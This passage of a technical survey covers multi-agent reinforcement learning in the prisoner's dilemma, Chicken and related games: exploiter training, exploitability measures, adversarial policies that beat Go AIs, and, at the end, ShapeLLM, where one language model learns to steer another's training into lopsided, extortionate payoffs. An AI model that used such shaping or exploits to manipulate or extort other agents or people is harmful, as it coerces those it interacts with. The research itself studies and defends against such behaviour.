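The table gives the share of each opponent type in each pool and the results when the trained agents played one another in the prisoner's dilemma. The pools differ in too many ways to determine the best shares by comparing them.

| Training | Naive learners | Learning agents or copies | Fixed policies | Play between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, naive learners only | 100% | 0% | 0% | Very low payoffs |
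| M-FOS, gradual schedule | 100% falling to 0% | 0% rising to 100% | 0% | Cooperation |
| COALA-PG, mixed pool | 75% | 25% | 0% | Cooperation, not reproduced |
| COALA-PG, no naive learners | 0% | 100% | 0% | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues, mixed pool | 0% | 50% | 50% | Cooperation |
| Weis and colleagues, no fixed policies | 0% | 100% | 0% | Defection |
| DUOS, first stage | 40% | 40% | 20% | Cooperation, with shared credit |

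Low payoffs between equals can result from training with too many naive learners, which leads the agents to try to extort each other with neither giving in, or with too few, in which case they never learn to reward cooperation. Training a new naive learner against a frozen agent, as Meulemans and colleagues did with LOLA, distinguishes the two cases.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Too many naive learners | Equals earn little together, and a new naive learner cooperates with a frozen agent on unfair terms |
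| Too few naive learners | Equals earn little together, and a new naive learner defects against a frozen agent |
| Too little variety among the opponents | The agent does not change its play during a match, whatever its opponent does |
| Revealing the opponent's identity | Changing the label changes the agent's play, even when the opponent's moves stay the same |
| Removing naive learners too early | Payoffs between equals fall as the share of naive learners shrinks |
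| Giving copies shared credit | Copies cooperate, but agents trained separately for their own payoffs do not cooperate with them |

Checking the order of exposure takes several training runs, because a single run can reach cooperation and later lose it, as some of the A2C runs did. Developers should also keep training for some time after the last naive learner has left the pool, as M-FOS's schedule does, and measure payoffs between equals throughout.

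To check that the same trained agent doesn't extort weaker opponents, the developer has to test it against new naive learners and record what they earn. If they earn less than the mutual-defection payoff, or cooperate but earn much less than the agent, then the agent has learned to cooperate only with other learning-aware agents. Adding more learning-aware opponents to the training pool may not fix this if the agent is recurrent, because it can learn to recognise them and treat them differently from naive learners.

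## Training against opponents built to exploit the agent

A mixed training pool contains only the kinds of opponent that its developer thought to include. Adversarial training adds opponents that search for the agent's weaknesses. The developer repeats a loop:

1. Freeze the agent.
2. Train an exploiter against it, which is an opponent trained solely to earn as much as possible from this one agent.
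3. Add the exploiter to the training pool.
4. Train the agent against the enlarged pool.
5. Return to step 1 with the new version of the agent.

Freezing the agent gives the exploiter a fixed opponent, so any standard reinforcement learning method can train the exploiter. If the agent adapts during play, the developer freezes its learning rule but lets its policy keep changing, so the exploiter can learn to steer those changes.

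### Choosing which exploiters to train against

The loop comes from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a framework that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They found that agents trained together fit their policies too closely to each other. They tested this in games including Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with light beams. Agents lost 34 to 72 per cent of their reward, depending on the map, when they played agents from separate training runs. A version of PSRO cut the loss to between 5.5 and 15 per cent.

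In PSRO, each player has a growing set of policies. The program plays these policies against one another, records the average payoffs in a table and uses the table to calculate a mixture for each player, which gives each of that player's policies a probability. Each player then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture and adds it to its own set.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the mixture matters. If each new policy trains only against the newest opponent, training cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play, a much older method, avoids this by giving all past opponents equal weight. PSRO can also weight them by a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. Once the table contains all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture.

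If an equilibrium gives some old opponents no weight, the agent can forget how to play against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore kept every policy's probability above a minimum.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the games that fill in the payoff table as the part of the framework that takes the most computation. With ten policies on each side there are 100 pairings, and adding one policy to each side requires 21 more.

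### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much more an exploiter earns against an agent than a reference strategy does. If U(ψ, A) is the average payoff per round that opponent ψ earns against agent A, then

exploitability(A) = max_ψ U(ψ, A) − U(reference, A).

Lee and colleagues use tit-for-tat as the reference in the prisoner's dilemma and random play in matching pennies. Nobody can try every possible opponent, so the payoff of a trained exploiter serves as an estimate of the maximum. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the framework, that such an estimate is only a lower bound, because a better exploiter might earn more.

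In matching pennies, random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so an agent's exploitability is the amount the exploiter wins from it. Exploitability is less simple in the prisoner's dilemma, as the long-run values for some fixed policies show (with payoffs of 5/3/1/0).

| Agent | Best reply earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Exploitability | Agent earns against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
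| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 or 0.5 |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 1.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 3.73 |

Always defecting and the generous policy both score 0 on exploitability, so the score means little unless it is reported with the agent's payoff from cooperative partners. Win-stay-lose-shift also scores 0, although a constant defector holds its payoff to 0.5. The extortioner appears exploitable only because the best reply gives in to it and tit-for-tat refuses. That best reply, the supposed exploiter, raises the extortioner's payoff from 1 to 3.73.

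### What zero-sum games showed

Researchers first tested this kind of training in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to beat simulated robots that had learned by self-play. The adversaries had 3 per cent as much training as their victims and won through odd behaviour, such as curling up into a ball. Retraining a victim against one adversary protected it from that adversary, but a new adversary trained against the retrained victim beat it again. The retrained victim also did worse against normal opponents.

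Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that the victims had faced too few kinds of adversary. They trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between improving the opponents against the frozen agent and improving the agent against all the opponents.

In a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many steps against agents trained with 80 opponents, but adversaries that kept training still won on average. In a simpler game, where one player must infer from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the target, training with two opponents protected agents as well as training with 16.

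This defence requires more training by the developer than by the attacker. Each of the 80 opponents trains for as long as the agent does, so the total amount of training is 81 times the agent's own. Czempin and Gleave argue that this is often acceptable, for instance when the developer can limit how many games outsiders play against the agent.

### DUOS's exploiter stage

Lee and colleagues applied the loop to DUOS, whose trained learning rule revises the agent's policy after every match. They first trained the rule for 800 steps without exploiters, then ran six rounds, each with a new exploiter and 200 more steps of training.

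The exploiter is a small neural network that chooses five cooperation probabilities for each match. Lee and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies to maximise its own payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches. Its inputs are DUOS's current probabilities, its own previous ones and how much of the lifetime has passed. It chooses after DUOS has updated, so it can respond to the exact policy it is about to face, an advantage few real opponents would have.

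In each round, they played the earlier versions of the rule against all the exploiters so far. They then chose the mixture of exploiters that minimized the highest payoff of any earlier version. Suppose version 1 earns 1 point against exploiter A and 2 against exploiter B, while version 2 earns 2 against A and 1 against B. An equal mixture limits both versions to 1.5 points, and any other mixture lets one of them earn more.

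This method gives more weight to exploiters against which DUOS earns less, although each exploiter trained only to raise its own payoff. These two goals agree in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter that earns a lot may get little or no weight if DUOS also does well against it.

The exploiters made up 30 per cent of the training pool, copies of the agent another 30 per cent, naive learners 25 per cent and fixed strategies 15 per cent. The fixed strategies included tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, win-stay-lose-shift, constant cooperation and constant defection. Another opponent played a nearly deterministic policy for up to ten matches before it began to learn.

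To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained new exploiters for twice as long as those in the pool and tested them on 1,024 new lifetimes.

| Game | Exploitability before | After | Change, with 95% interval | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to +0.057) | 3 of 5 |

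The improvement in matching pennies is clear. DUOS also did better there against other methods, going from losing to SHAPER by 0.092 points a round to winning by 0.019. In the prisoner's dilemma, the interval includes zero, so the experiment showed no clear gain. Exploitability there was already low before the exploiter stage, which left less room for improvement.

Even the matching pennies result doesn't isolate the effect of the exploiters. The later rule was trained for 1,200 more steps than the earlier one, and its pool gained new fixed strategies and naive learners with varied step sizes. To separate these effects, a developer would have to give a control agent the same extra training without exploiters.

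#### The tournament

DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma tournament with an average of 2.18 points a round, ahead of LOLA with 1.96. It lost six pairings, but never by more than 0.27 points. It out-earned only two opponents, the naive learner and Reciprocator, a method that shapes opponents through rewards tied to their payoffs. DUOS's first place did not depend solely on exploiting the naive learner, since it would still lead LOLA by 1.93 to 1.83 if pairings with that learner were excluded.

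The exploiter stage contributed almost nothing to this win, since the earlier rule would also have come first, with 2.16. In matching pennies, the stage raised DUOS from fourth place to second.

Lee and colleagues also combined the results of five games on a scale from 0 for the lowest-scoring entrant to 1 for the highest. DUOS averaged 0.815, SHAPER 0.713 and M-FOS 0.614, but DUOS came third in Chicken and Coin Game.

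### Why mixed motives make the loop harder

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's theory focuses on two-player zero-sum games and its guarantees do not hold beyond them. In these games, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, so finding one is enough. In games with many equilibria, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Lanctot and colleagues warned that policies trained against one equilibrium can overfit to it.

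The developer must also decide what the exploiter should maximise. An exploiter that maximises its own payoff may gain without the agent losing anything. Against an extortioner, for example, it earns the most by always cooperating. Adding full cooperators to the pool would reward the agent for demanding more, so the training loop could strengthen the extortion it was supposed to prevent.

Rewarding the adversary for the agent's losses causes a different problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the adversary then defects in every round, which holds any agent to at most 1 point. The agent's best reply is to defect as well, so it learns nothing about how to reach a fair split. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the term self-sabotage for an adversary acting against its own interests in the game to hurt its partner.

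Their example is a one-shot game in which both players receive the same reward. The agent chooses A or B, and the adversary has one move that suits A, one that suits B and a third, E, that gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward always plays E, so the agent cannot improve its reward by changing its policy.

### Adversaries that must be rational

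Lauffer and colleagues solve this by requiring each adversary to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one policy a partner might play. This rules out E in the example, since another move always does better. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still play the move that suits B, and the agent can learn from this. The agent ends up playing A and B equally often, which earns it at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

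Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) enforces the requirement by adding a manipulator, a training partner for the adversary. The adversary trains almost entirely to maximise its own reward in a separate copy of the game, where it plays with the manipulator. The manipulator uses opponent shaping. Like LOLA, it differentiates through the adversary's next updates to find play that will lead the adversary to a policy that hurts the agent in the real game. Developers discard the manipulator after training.

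The method exposed a weakness in an agent trained for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a rational adversary. It relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary went counterclockwise.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested RPG in a grid game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. They used one kind of rational adversary that minimises the agent's reward and another that maximises the agent's regret, which is how much more a second trained agent earns than the first with the same adversary.

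| How the agent trained | Reward in training | Against a reward-minimising adversary | Against a regret-maximising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely because the adversary did not collect coins. Agents trained with either version of RPG kept most of their reward under both attacks.

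Lauffer and colleagues cannot guarantee that training converges to rational adversaries. The manipulators also slow training, and they tripled the training time in a version that trains several different policies at once.

The rationality requirement is weaker protection against extortion than these results suggest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it rules out no policy, because an equalizer strategy fixes its opponent's payoff, which makes every policy a best response to it. To rule any out, a developer would have to require a best response to a narrower set of partners, such as those an agent is likely to meet. Aggression can also be rational. In Lauffer and colleagues' version of Chicken, the rational adversary always drives straight, which is the best response to a partner who swerves, and the agent learns to swerve.

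### Training against an approximate best responder

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) replaced the growing pool with one opponent, called the detective, that adapts to whatever policy the agent has. LOLA predicts one or a few of its opponent's updates, while the detective approximates the best response an opponent would reach once it had finished learning.

The detective is a neural network trained to maximise its own payoff against the current agent and earlier versions of it, with random noise added to their weights. The detective simulates a few steps of play after each of its possible moves to predict how the agent would react.

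If a_t and b_t are the agent's and detective's moves in state s_t, R is the agent's total payoff and φ is the detective's parameters, the agent follows the gradient

E[R · Σ_t (∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + ∇_θ log π_φ(b_t | π_θ, s_t))].

The term with π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the ordinary policy gradient. The other term measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the detective's moves, so the agent learns to make cooperation the detective's best reply. The agent also trains in self-play.

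In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where a tree search replaced the detective, the agent learned tit-for-tat. In Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the agent against a different search program, which looks for the best reply to a given policy. This program always cooperated with their agent, but against POLA, a successor to LOLA, it earned more by defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

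The agents trained against the detective also retaliated more reliably than POLA agents. When the two kinds played each other, the agents trained against the detective defected 84 per cent of the time after POLA defected against their cooperation. POLA agents defected 31 per cent of the time when the roles were reversed.

Training against the detective alone, without self-play, did not make the agent restrained. It learned to defect in the first round and then play tit-for-tat, and when Aghajohari and colleagues used exact payoffs, it learned a ZD extortion strategy. M-FOS had similarly learned to extort a best-responding opponent.

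The self-play term counters this by, in effect, sharing the payoff equally. Aghajohari and colleagues proved that, in a symmetric game, following its gradient is equivalent to training both copies to maximise their combined payoff. The objective therefore includes cooperation between copies, as in DUOS.

### Signs that the training has failed

A low exploitability score may only mean that the exploiter was weak. The self-play agent in Lauffer and colleagues' coin game kept a reward of 0.96 against one rational adversary but fell to 0.16 against the other. A developer who ran only the first test would have called the agent robust. Training can also make an exploiter less effective. In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave's adversaries got worse on average against self-play agents after 20 million steps.

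Developers can check their exploiters on an agent with a known weakness. For example, a competent exploiter should earn close to 5 points a round against an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers should also vary the training algorithm and the random seed, and keep training until the exploiter's payoff stops rising.

Cycling appears when a new version of the agent beats the latest exploiter but loses to an earlier one. In rock-paper-scissors, Lauffer and colleagues' adversary and agent kept switching moves to counter each other until the manipulator looked more than eight updates ahead. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that exploitability can rise from one PSRO round to the next even without an obvious cycle. The last version, which Lee and colleagues deployed, is therefore not always the best. It is safer to save every version and compare them against the same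 set of exploiters.

An agent may also be robust only to the exploiters it trained against. A sign of this is that a new exploiter, trained against the finished agent, earns much more than the exploiters in the pool. The best-known example is from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that won over 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. The same adversaries lost to amateurs. KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers trained it against the attack.

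Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same kind of attack.

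## Checking that a resistant agent is not aggressive

A resistant agent may still be aggressive, because an agent that always pushes others to give in can also be hard to exploit. The prisoner's dilemma partly hides this problem, because a player facing a constant defector does best in each round by defecting too. In Chicken, the best reply to an opponent who drives straight is to swerve. Refusing to swerve causes a crash that hurts both players, so the game tests how large a loss an agent will accept to avoid giving in.

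### LOLA agents that would not swerve

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a crash costs each player 100 points. If only one player drives straight, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0.

Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 0.94 a round and the learner −0.97, so the learner swerved almost every time. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each. Payoffs sum to zero in every round without a crash, so the two agents crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA starts driving straight with high probability after a single update against most random policies. This forces most learners to swerve, but when two LOLA agents play each other, both keep driving straight and they crash.

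LOLA cooperates almost fully with its copies in the prisoner's dilemma, so a developer who tested self-play only in that game would have missed the problem.

In Chicken, an opponent can make LOLA swerve by committing first. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, it averaged −0.94 and LOLA averaged 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. The game therefore rewards agents for committing to aggression early, which is dangerous if both do.

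### A rule that yields and a rule that does not

Lee and colleagues used milder payoffs. If both players swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. They compared two versions of DUOS, the agent with a trained learning rule. They trained one version's rule on the prisoner's dilemma and had it play Chicken without further training, and they trained the other's on Chicken using the same procedure.

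| | Trained on the prisoner's dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.020 | 0.885 |
| DUOS's payoff against M-FOS | 0.108 | 0.979 |
| M-FOS's payoff against DUOS | 0.303 | 3.872 |
| DUOS's payoff against a copy | 2.920 | 2.903 |
| DUOS's tournament score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| DUOS's rank among six entrants | 1 | 3 |
| M-FOS's tournament score | 1.60 | 2.31 |

Exploitability is again how much more a new exploiter earns than tit-for-tat. Driving straight at a player who always swerves earns 4, only 1 point more than mutual swerving, so an exploitability of 0.885 is close to the largest advantage an exploiter could have over a cooperative partner. The exploiter did hardly any better than tit-for-tat against the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma.

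When DUOS refuses to yield to M-FOS, both lose, but M-FOS loses more, as the aggressor does in extortion. M-FOS had trained only against naive learners and drove straight. The Chicken rule made DUOS swerve, which raised DUOS's payoff by 0.87 a round because swerving alone earns 1 and crashing earns 0. It also raised M-FOS's payoff by 3.57.

This pairing explains the whole rise in M-FOS's tournament score. The score is an average over five opponents, so a gain of 3.57 against one of them raises it by 0.71, from 1.60 to 2.31. POLA, the successor to LOLA, rose from 1.60 to 2.20. Both overtook DUOS, which fell to third place even though its score had gone up. If developers copied the winner of this tournament, they would choose M-FOS, the aggressive agent, because DUOS yielded to it.

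Self-play scores are almost the same for the two rules, so they give no hint of this difference.

Training against exploiters may not teach an agent to stand firm in Chicken. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff does best by swerving when its opponent never swerves, which makes the agent profitable to exploit.

The rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma resists extortion, but it is also aggressive. Against a naive learner in Chicken, it earned 3.51 a round and the learner earned 1.74, although both could have earned 3. It may drive straight against M-FOS only because it learned to answer defection with defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where doing so does not lower a player's immediate payoff.

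Whether standing firm raises an agent's score also depends on how many aggressors there are. Lee and colleagues later added SHAPER, which drives straight too. The rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma then dropped from first place to third, and its score fell from 1.81 to 1.52. Reciprocator and the naive learner, which both mostly swerve for aggressors, took the top two places. M-FOS and SHAPER mostly crashed into each other, scoring 0.06 and 0.26 a round.

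### Yielding only some of the time

An agent can also yield just often enough to limit its losses without making aggression profitable. Suppose it swerves if its opponent swerved in the last round, and otherwise drives straight with probability p. With Lee and colleagues' payoffs, an opponent that always drives straight averages 4(1 − p) per round in a long match, and one that alternates between driving straight and swerving averages 3.5 − p. If p is slightly above one half, both averages are below the 3 that an opponent earns by always swerving, which is its best reply.

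This agent earns about 0.5 a round against a driver who never swerves, and the aggressor earns about 2. The agent earns somewhat less than it would by yielding, but the aggressor would do better by cooperating. When two copies of the agent play each other, they swerve steadily, and after one accidental aggressive move they retaliate about once on average before returning to cooperation.

The same design doesn't work when the penalty for a crash is 100 points. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, an alternating opponent averages (1 − p)/2 and would get 0 by cooperating, so only p = 1 removes the gain from alternating. But an agent with p = 1 crashes in nearly every round against a driver who never swerves. An agent for such a game needs a different form of retaliation, and a developer cannot assume that a policy tested with mild crashes will be safe with severe ones.

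### Agents trained to reciprocate

Several methods change training so that an agent learns to return both help and harm, instead of relying on its own immediate payoff to produce this behaviour.

#### Keeping an account of defections

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) for games in which cooperating takes many steps. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes its "debit", a tally of how much an opponent has gained compared with a cooperative policy known in advance. Once the debit is large enough, the agent switches to a selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain. The agent therefore defects against a constant defector and cooperates with a copy of itself. The same punishments give a naive learner a reason to cooperate. The agent's policies are fixed before play, so it cannot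 steer the learner by changing them.

Learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this idea to opponents that are still learning. The agent trains one policy to maximise the players' combined payoff and a punishment policy to minimise the opponent's payoff. It also fits two models to the opponent's moves. The first assumes that the opponent is learning to maximise the combined payoff, and the second makes no such assumption. If the first model fits clearly worse, the agent uses the punishment policy for the next match.

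In the prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, L-TFT cooperates with copies of itself. It punishes defectors and selfish naive learners, which leaves both sides with low payoffs. An opponent that can predict the results of L-TFT's test also cooperates eventually, but may gain a small advantage first.

L-TFT assumes that both players' payoffs are known and that developers agree on what to maximise. An agent trained to a different standard of fairness could look like a defector, so two agents that were both trained to be fair might punish each other. In Chicken, punishing means driving straight, so the agents crash if both punish at once. L-TFT agents avoid this by announcing when they are punishing, but an agent from another developer might not recognise the announcement.

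#### Reciprocator

Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator adds a bonus to the agent's ordinary reward. For each move, it estimates the move's influence, which is how much the move raised or lowered the other player's expected payoff compared with that player's average expectation under the mover's policy. It then keeps a balance:

new balance = old balance + opponent's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the opponent.

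The bonus for each move is the balance before the move multiplied by the agent's influence on the opponent. If the opponent has built up a balance of 2, a move that helps it by 1 earns the agent a bonus of 2 and reduces the balance to 1, provided the opponent's own move has no new influence. If the balance is −2, a move that harms the opponent by 1 also earns a bonus of 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, two Reciprocators averaged −1.06 each. When Reciprocator played a naive learner, the scores were −1.03 and −1.06, nearly even and close to the −1 each player gets under full cooperation. M-FOS earned only slightly more than Reciprocator, −0.98 to −1.06. In Coin Game, Reciprocator also got naive learners to take more of their own coins, and both players earned positive rewards.

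One weakness of the formula is that influence depends on what the agent has come to expect, so a partner that always cooperates eventually has no measured influence. Zhou and colleagues saw the bonus fade this way in one form of the prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocator then behaved like a naive learner and began to defect against its cooperative partner. The partner's retaliation restored the bonus, and the cycle repeated. A partner that always defects should also lose its measured influence, leaving Reciprocator to learn defection from its ordinary reward, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

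#### LOQA and Advantage Alignment

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an opponent is more likely to choose moves with higher expected payoffs. If the agent defects more often after the opponent defects, it lowers the opponent's expected payoff from defecting, which makes the opponent less likely to defect under this assumption. LOQA includes this effect in its policy gradient and, unlike LOLA, does not simulate the opponent's updates.

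In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat. In Coin Game, copies playing each other averaged 0.30 points a step, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and LOQA averaged −0.05 against a constant defector. LOQA was not tested against a naive learner that kept updating during the test. With longer training, games became uniformly cooperative, and the policy then became less likely to retaliate. In Coin Game, training LOQA against earlier versions of itself made it harder for a defector to exploit.

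Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified this approach. A player's advantage in a round, A, is how much more it expects to earn after the moves in that round than it expected before them. Ordinary policy gradients reinforce moves according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A*_t = A¹_t + βγ · (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k) · A²_t,

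where A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is the opponent's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far compared with its expectations.

Suppose βγ is 1 and the sum is 2. A move with an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the opponent gets a modified advantage of −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, so training reinforces it even though it hurts the agent. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −2.5 and training discourages the same move. The agent learns to help opponents after good experiences and harm them after bad ones.

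Advantage Alignment also learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In Coin Game, it cooperated with copies of itself and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect did not exploit it. Duque and colleagues got similar results in a negotiation game. By contrast, agents trained on their combined reward in that game cooperated with one another, but selfish agents exploited them. Duque and colleagues froze the policies before testing, so these results do not show how Advantage Alignment would treat a naive learner while both are adapting.

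They also proved that the added term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have already reached. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the proof doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated investment market with several players, but the two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent check of the original results.

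### Which results hold up

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma results of LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Reciprocator before admitting them to their tournaments.

| Method | Version tested | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | Settings in the paper | 1 of 3 |
| LOQA | Settings in the released code | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment | Rebuilt, with two sets of payoffs | 0 of 6 |
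| Reciprocator | Formula in the paper | 0 of 8 |
| Reciprocator | Released code | 8 of 8 |

Lee and colleagues excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment, so neither has results against the other entrants in these tournaments. The failure is less conclusive for Advantage Alignment, because its paper does not give the payoffs for its prisoner's dilemma experiment and the code for that experiment has not been released. The reconstruction may therefore have differed from the original in an important detail.

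Reciprocator, run from its released code, did much worse than its paper suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs on the 5/3/1/0 scale, all eight opponents earned more than it did. M-FOS earned 2.61 a round against Reciprocator's 1.55, and even the naive learner earned 1.93 against its 1.08.

Reciprocator also lost heavily in Coin Game, averaging −0.87 points a step against SHAPER, which averaged 0.64, and −0.62 against M-FOS, which averaged 0.57. The test was somewhat unfair to Reciprocator, because lifetimes lasted 16 matches and in the original experiments it influenced opponents only after about 25. The losses still matter for developers who expect short interactions, since an agent that needs many matches to deter exploitation has no protection in the first few.

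### A four-part acceptance test

The following test checks whether an agent resists extortion without being aggressive. Each part of the test should report both players' payoffs, so that developers can see any harm to others as well as what the agent loses by resisting.

1. **A fresh exploiter.** Train a new exploiter against the finished agent. It should earn no more than it would by cooperating fully on equal terms, and the agent's own payoff should stay acceptable.
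2. **A naive learner.** Pair the agent with new naive learners for whole lifetimes. The learners should end up cooperating for a nearly equal share, and should never average less than the mutual-defection payoff.
3. **Copies and independently trained cooperators.** Pair the agent with copies, with agents from other training runs and with cooperative agents trained by other methods. All should earn close to the mutual-cooperation payoff.
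4. **A game where standing firm is costly.** In Chicken, the agent should swerve with partners who swerve, including naive learners. An opponent that persistently drives straight should earn less than it would by swerving, and the agent should crash no more often than necessary to achieve this.

No part can stand in for the others. LOLA, for example, passes with copies in the prisoner's dilemma but fails with them in Chicken.

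The table applies the test to the published agents. The first three parts use results from the prisoner's dilemma unless it names another game.

| Agent | Fresh exploiter | Naive learner | Copies and other cooperators | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS, trained on the prisoner's dilemma | Pass, with exploitability of 0.078 | Fail, learner earns 0.90 | Pass with copies and other training runs | Fail, resists M-FOS but pushes the naive learner |
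| M-FOS, trained on naive learners | Not tested | Fail, learner earns 1.08 | Fail, copies earn little | Fail, drives straight |
| LOLA | Fail, M-FOS learns to exploit it | Close to an even split in Lee and colleagues' tournament | Pass with copies | Fail, copies crash |
| Reciprocator | Mixed, small loss to M-FOS in its own paper but a large one in the tournament | Learner gets at least a nearly equal share | Pass with copies | Fail, yields to M-FOS and SHAPER |
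| LOQA | Constant defector only, in Coin Game | Not tested | Pass in Coin Game | Not tested |
| Advantage Alignment | Constant defector only, in Coin Game | Not tested | Pass in Coin Game | Not tested |

None of these agents is known to pass all four parts. The hand-built generous policy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) passes the first three in the prisoner's dilemma when players observe each other's moves correctly, so it is a useful benchmark for a trained agent. It would need new probabilities for Chicken because the payoffs are different.

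Different failures in Chicken can require opposite fixes. If an opponent that always drives straight earns more than it would by swerving, the agent yields too readily and needs to retaliate more often. If copies of the agent crash into each other, or naive learners have to swerve while it drives straight, the agent is too aggressive and more retaliation would make it worse. The developer must check for both problems, as DUOS's two rules show. The rule learned by training on Chicken made the agent yield to M-FOS, while the rule that made it stand firm also made it take an unfair share from the naive learner.

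## Extortion and resistance in language model agents

To have a language model play the prisoner's dilemma, researchers describe the payoffs and earlier moves in a prompt and read the model's reply as its move. The model's policy therefore depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The model cooperated on its first move 60 per cent of the time when the two moves were labelled H and K, but 12 per cent when they were labelled I and X.

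Language models can adapt through further training, which changes their weights as it does for any naive learner. They can also adapt without changing their weights, by responding to the history in their context window, the text they can read at once. Weis and colleagues' experiments with small sequence models showed that adaptation within a match is enough to make an agent extortable. Many deployed models adapt only within the context window during use, because their developers change the weights only between releases.

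### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues investigated whether one language model could steer another's training. SHAPER stores its evidence about the opponent in a recurrent memory, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no such memory. The new method, ShapeLLM, puts this evidence in the prompt instead. The prompts for the shaper and the naive learner both contain the rules and both players' last moves, but only the shaper's includes a count of each of the four outcomes so far in the lifetime.

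Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it with small sets of trainable weights added, and each move is a single token. A lifetime is five matches of 20 rounds each, played in five parallel copies. The learner updates after every match, while the shaper updates only at the end of the lifetime, to increase its total payoff. After training, each pair played 100 matches, with the following average payoffs per round.

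| Game | Payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper / naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4/3/1/0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 / 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 1 or −1 | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 / −0.99 |
| Chicken | Both swerve 2, swerve alone 1, drive straight alone 3, crash −5 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 / 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | Both stag 4, stag alone 0, hare alone 3, both hare 1 | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 / 3.96 |
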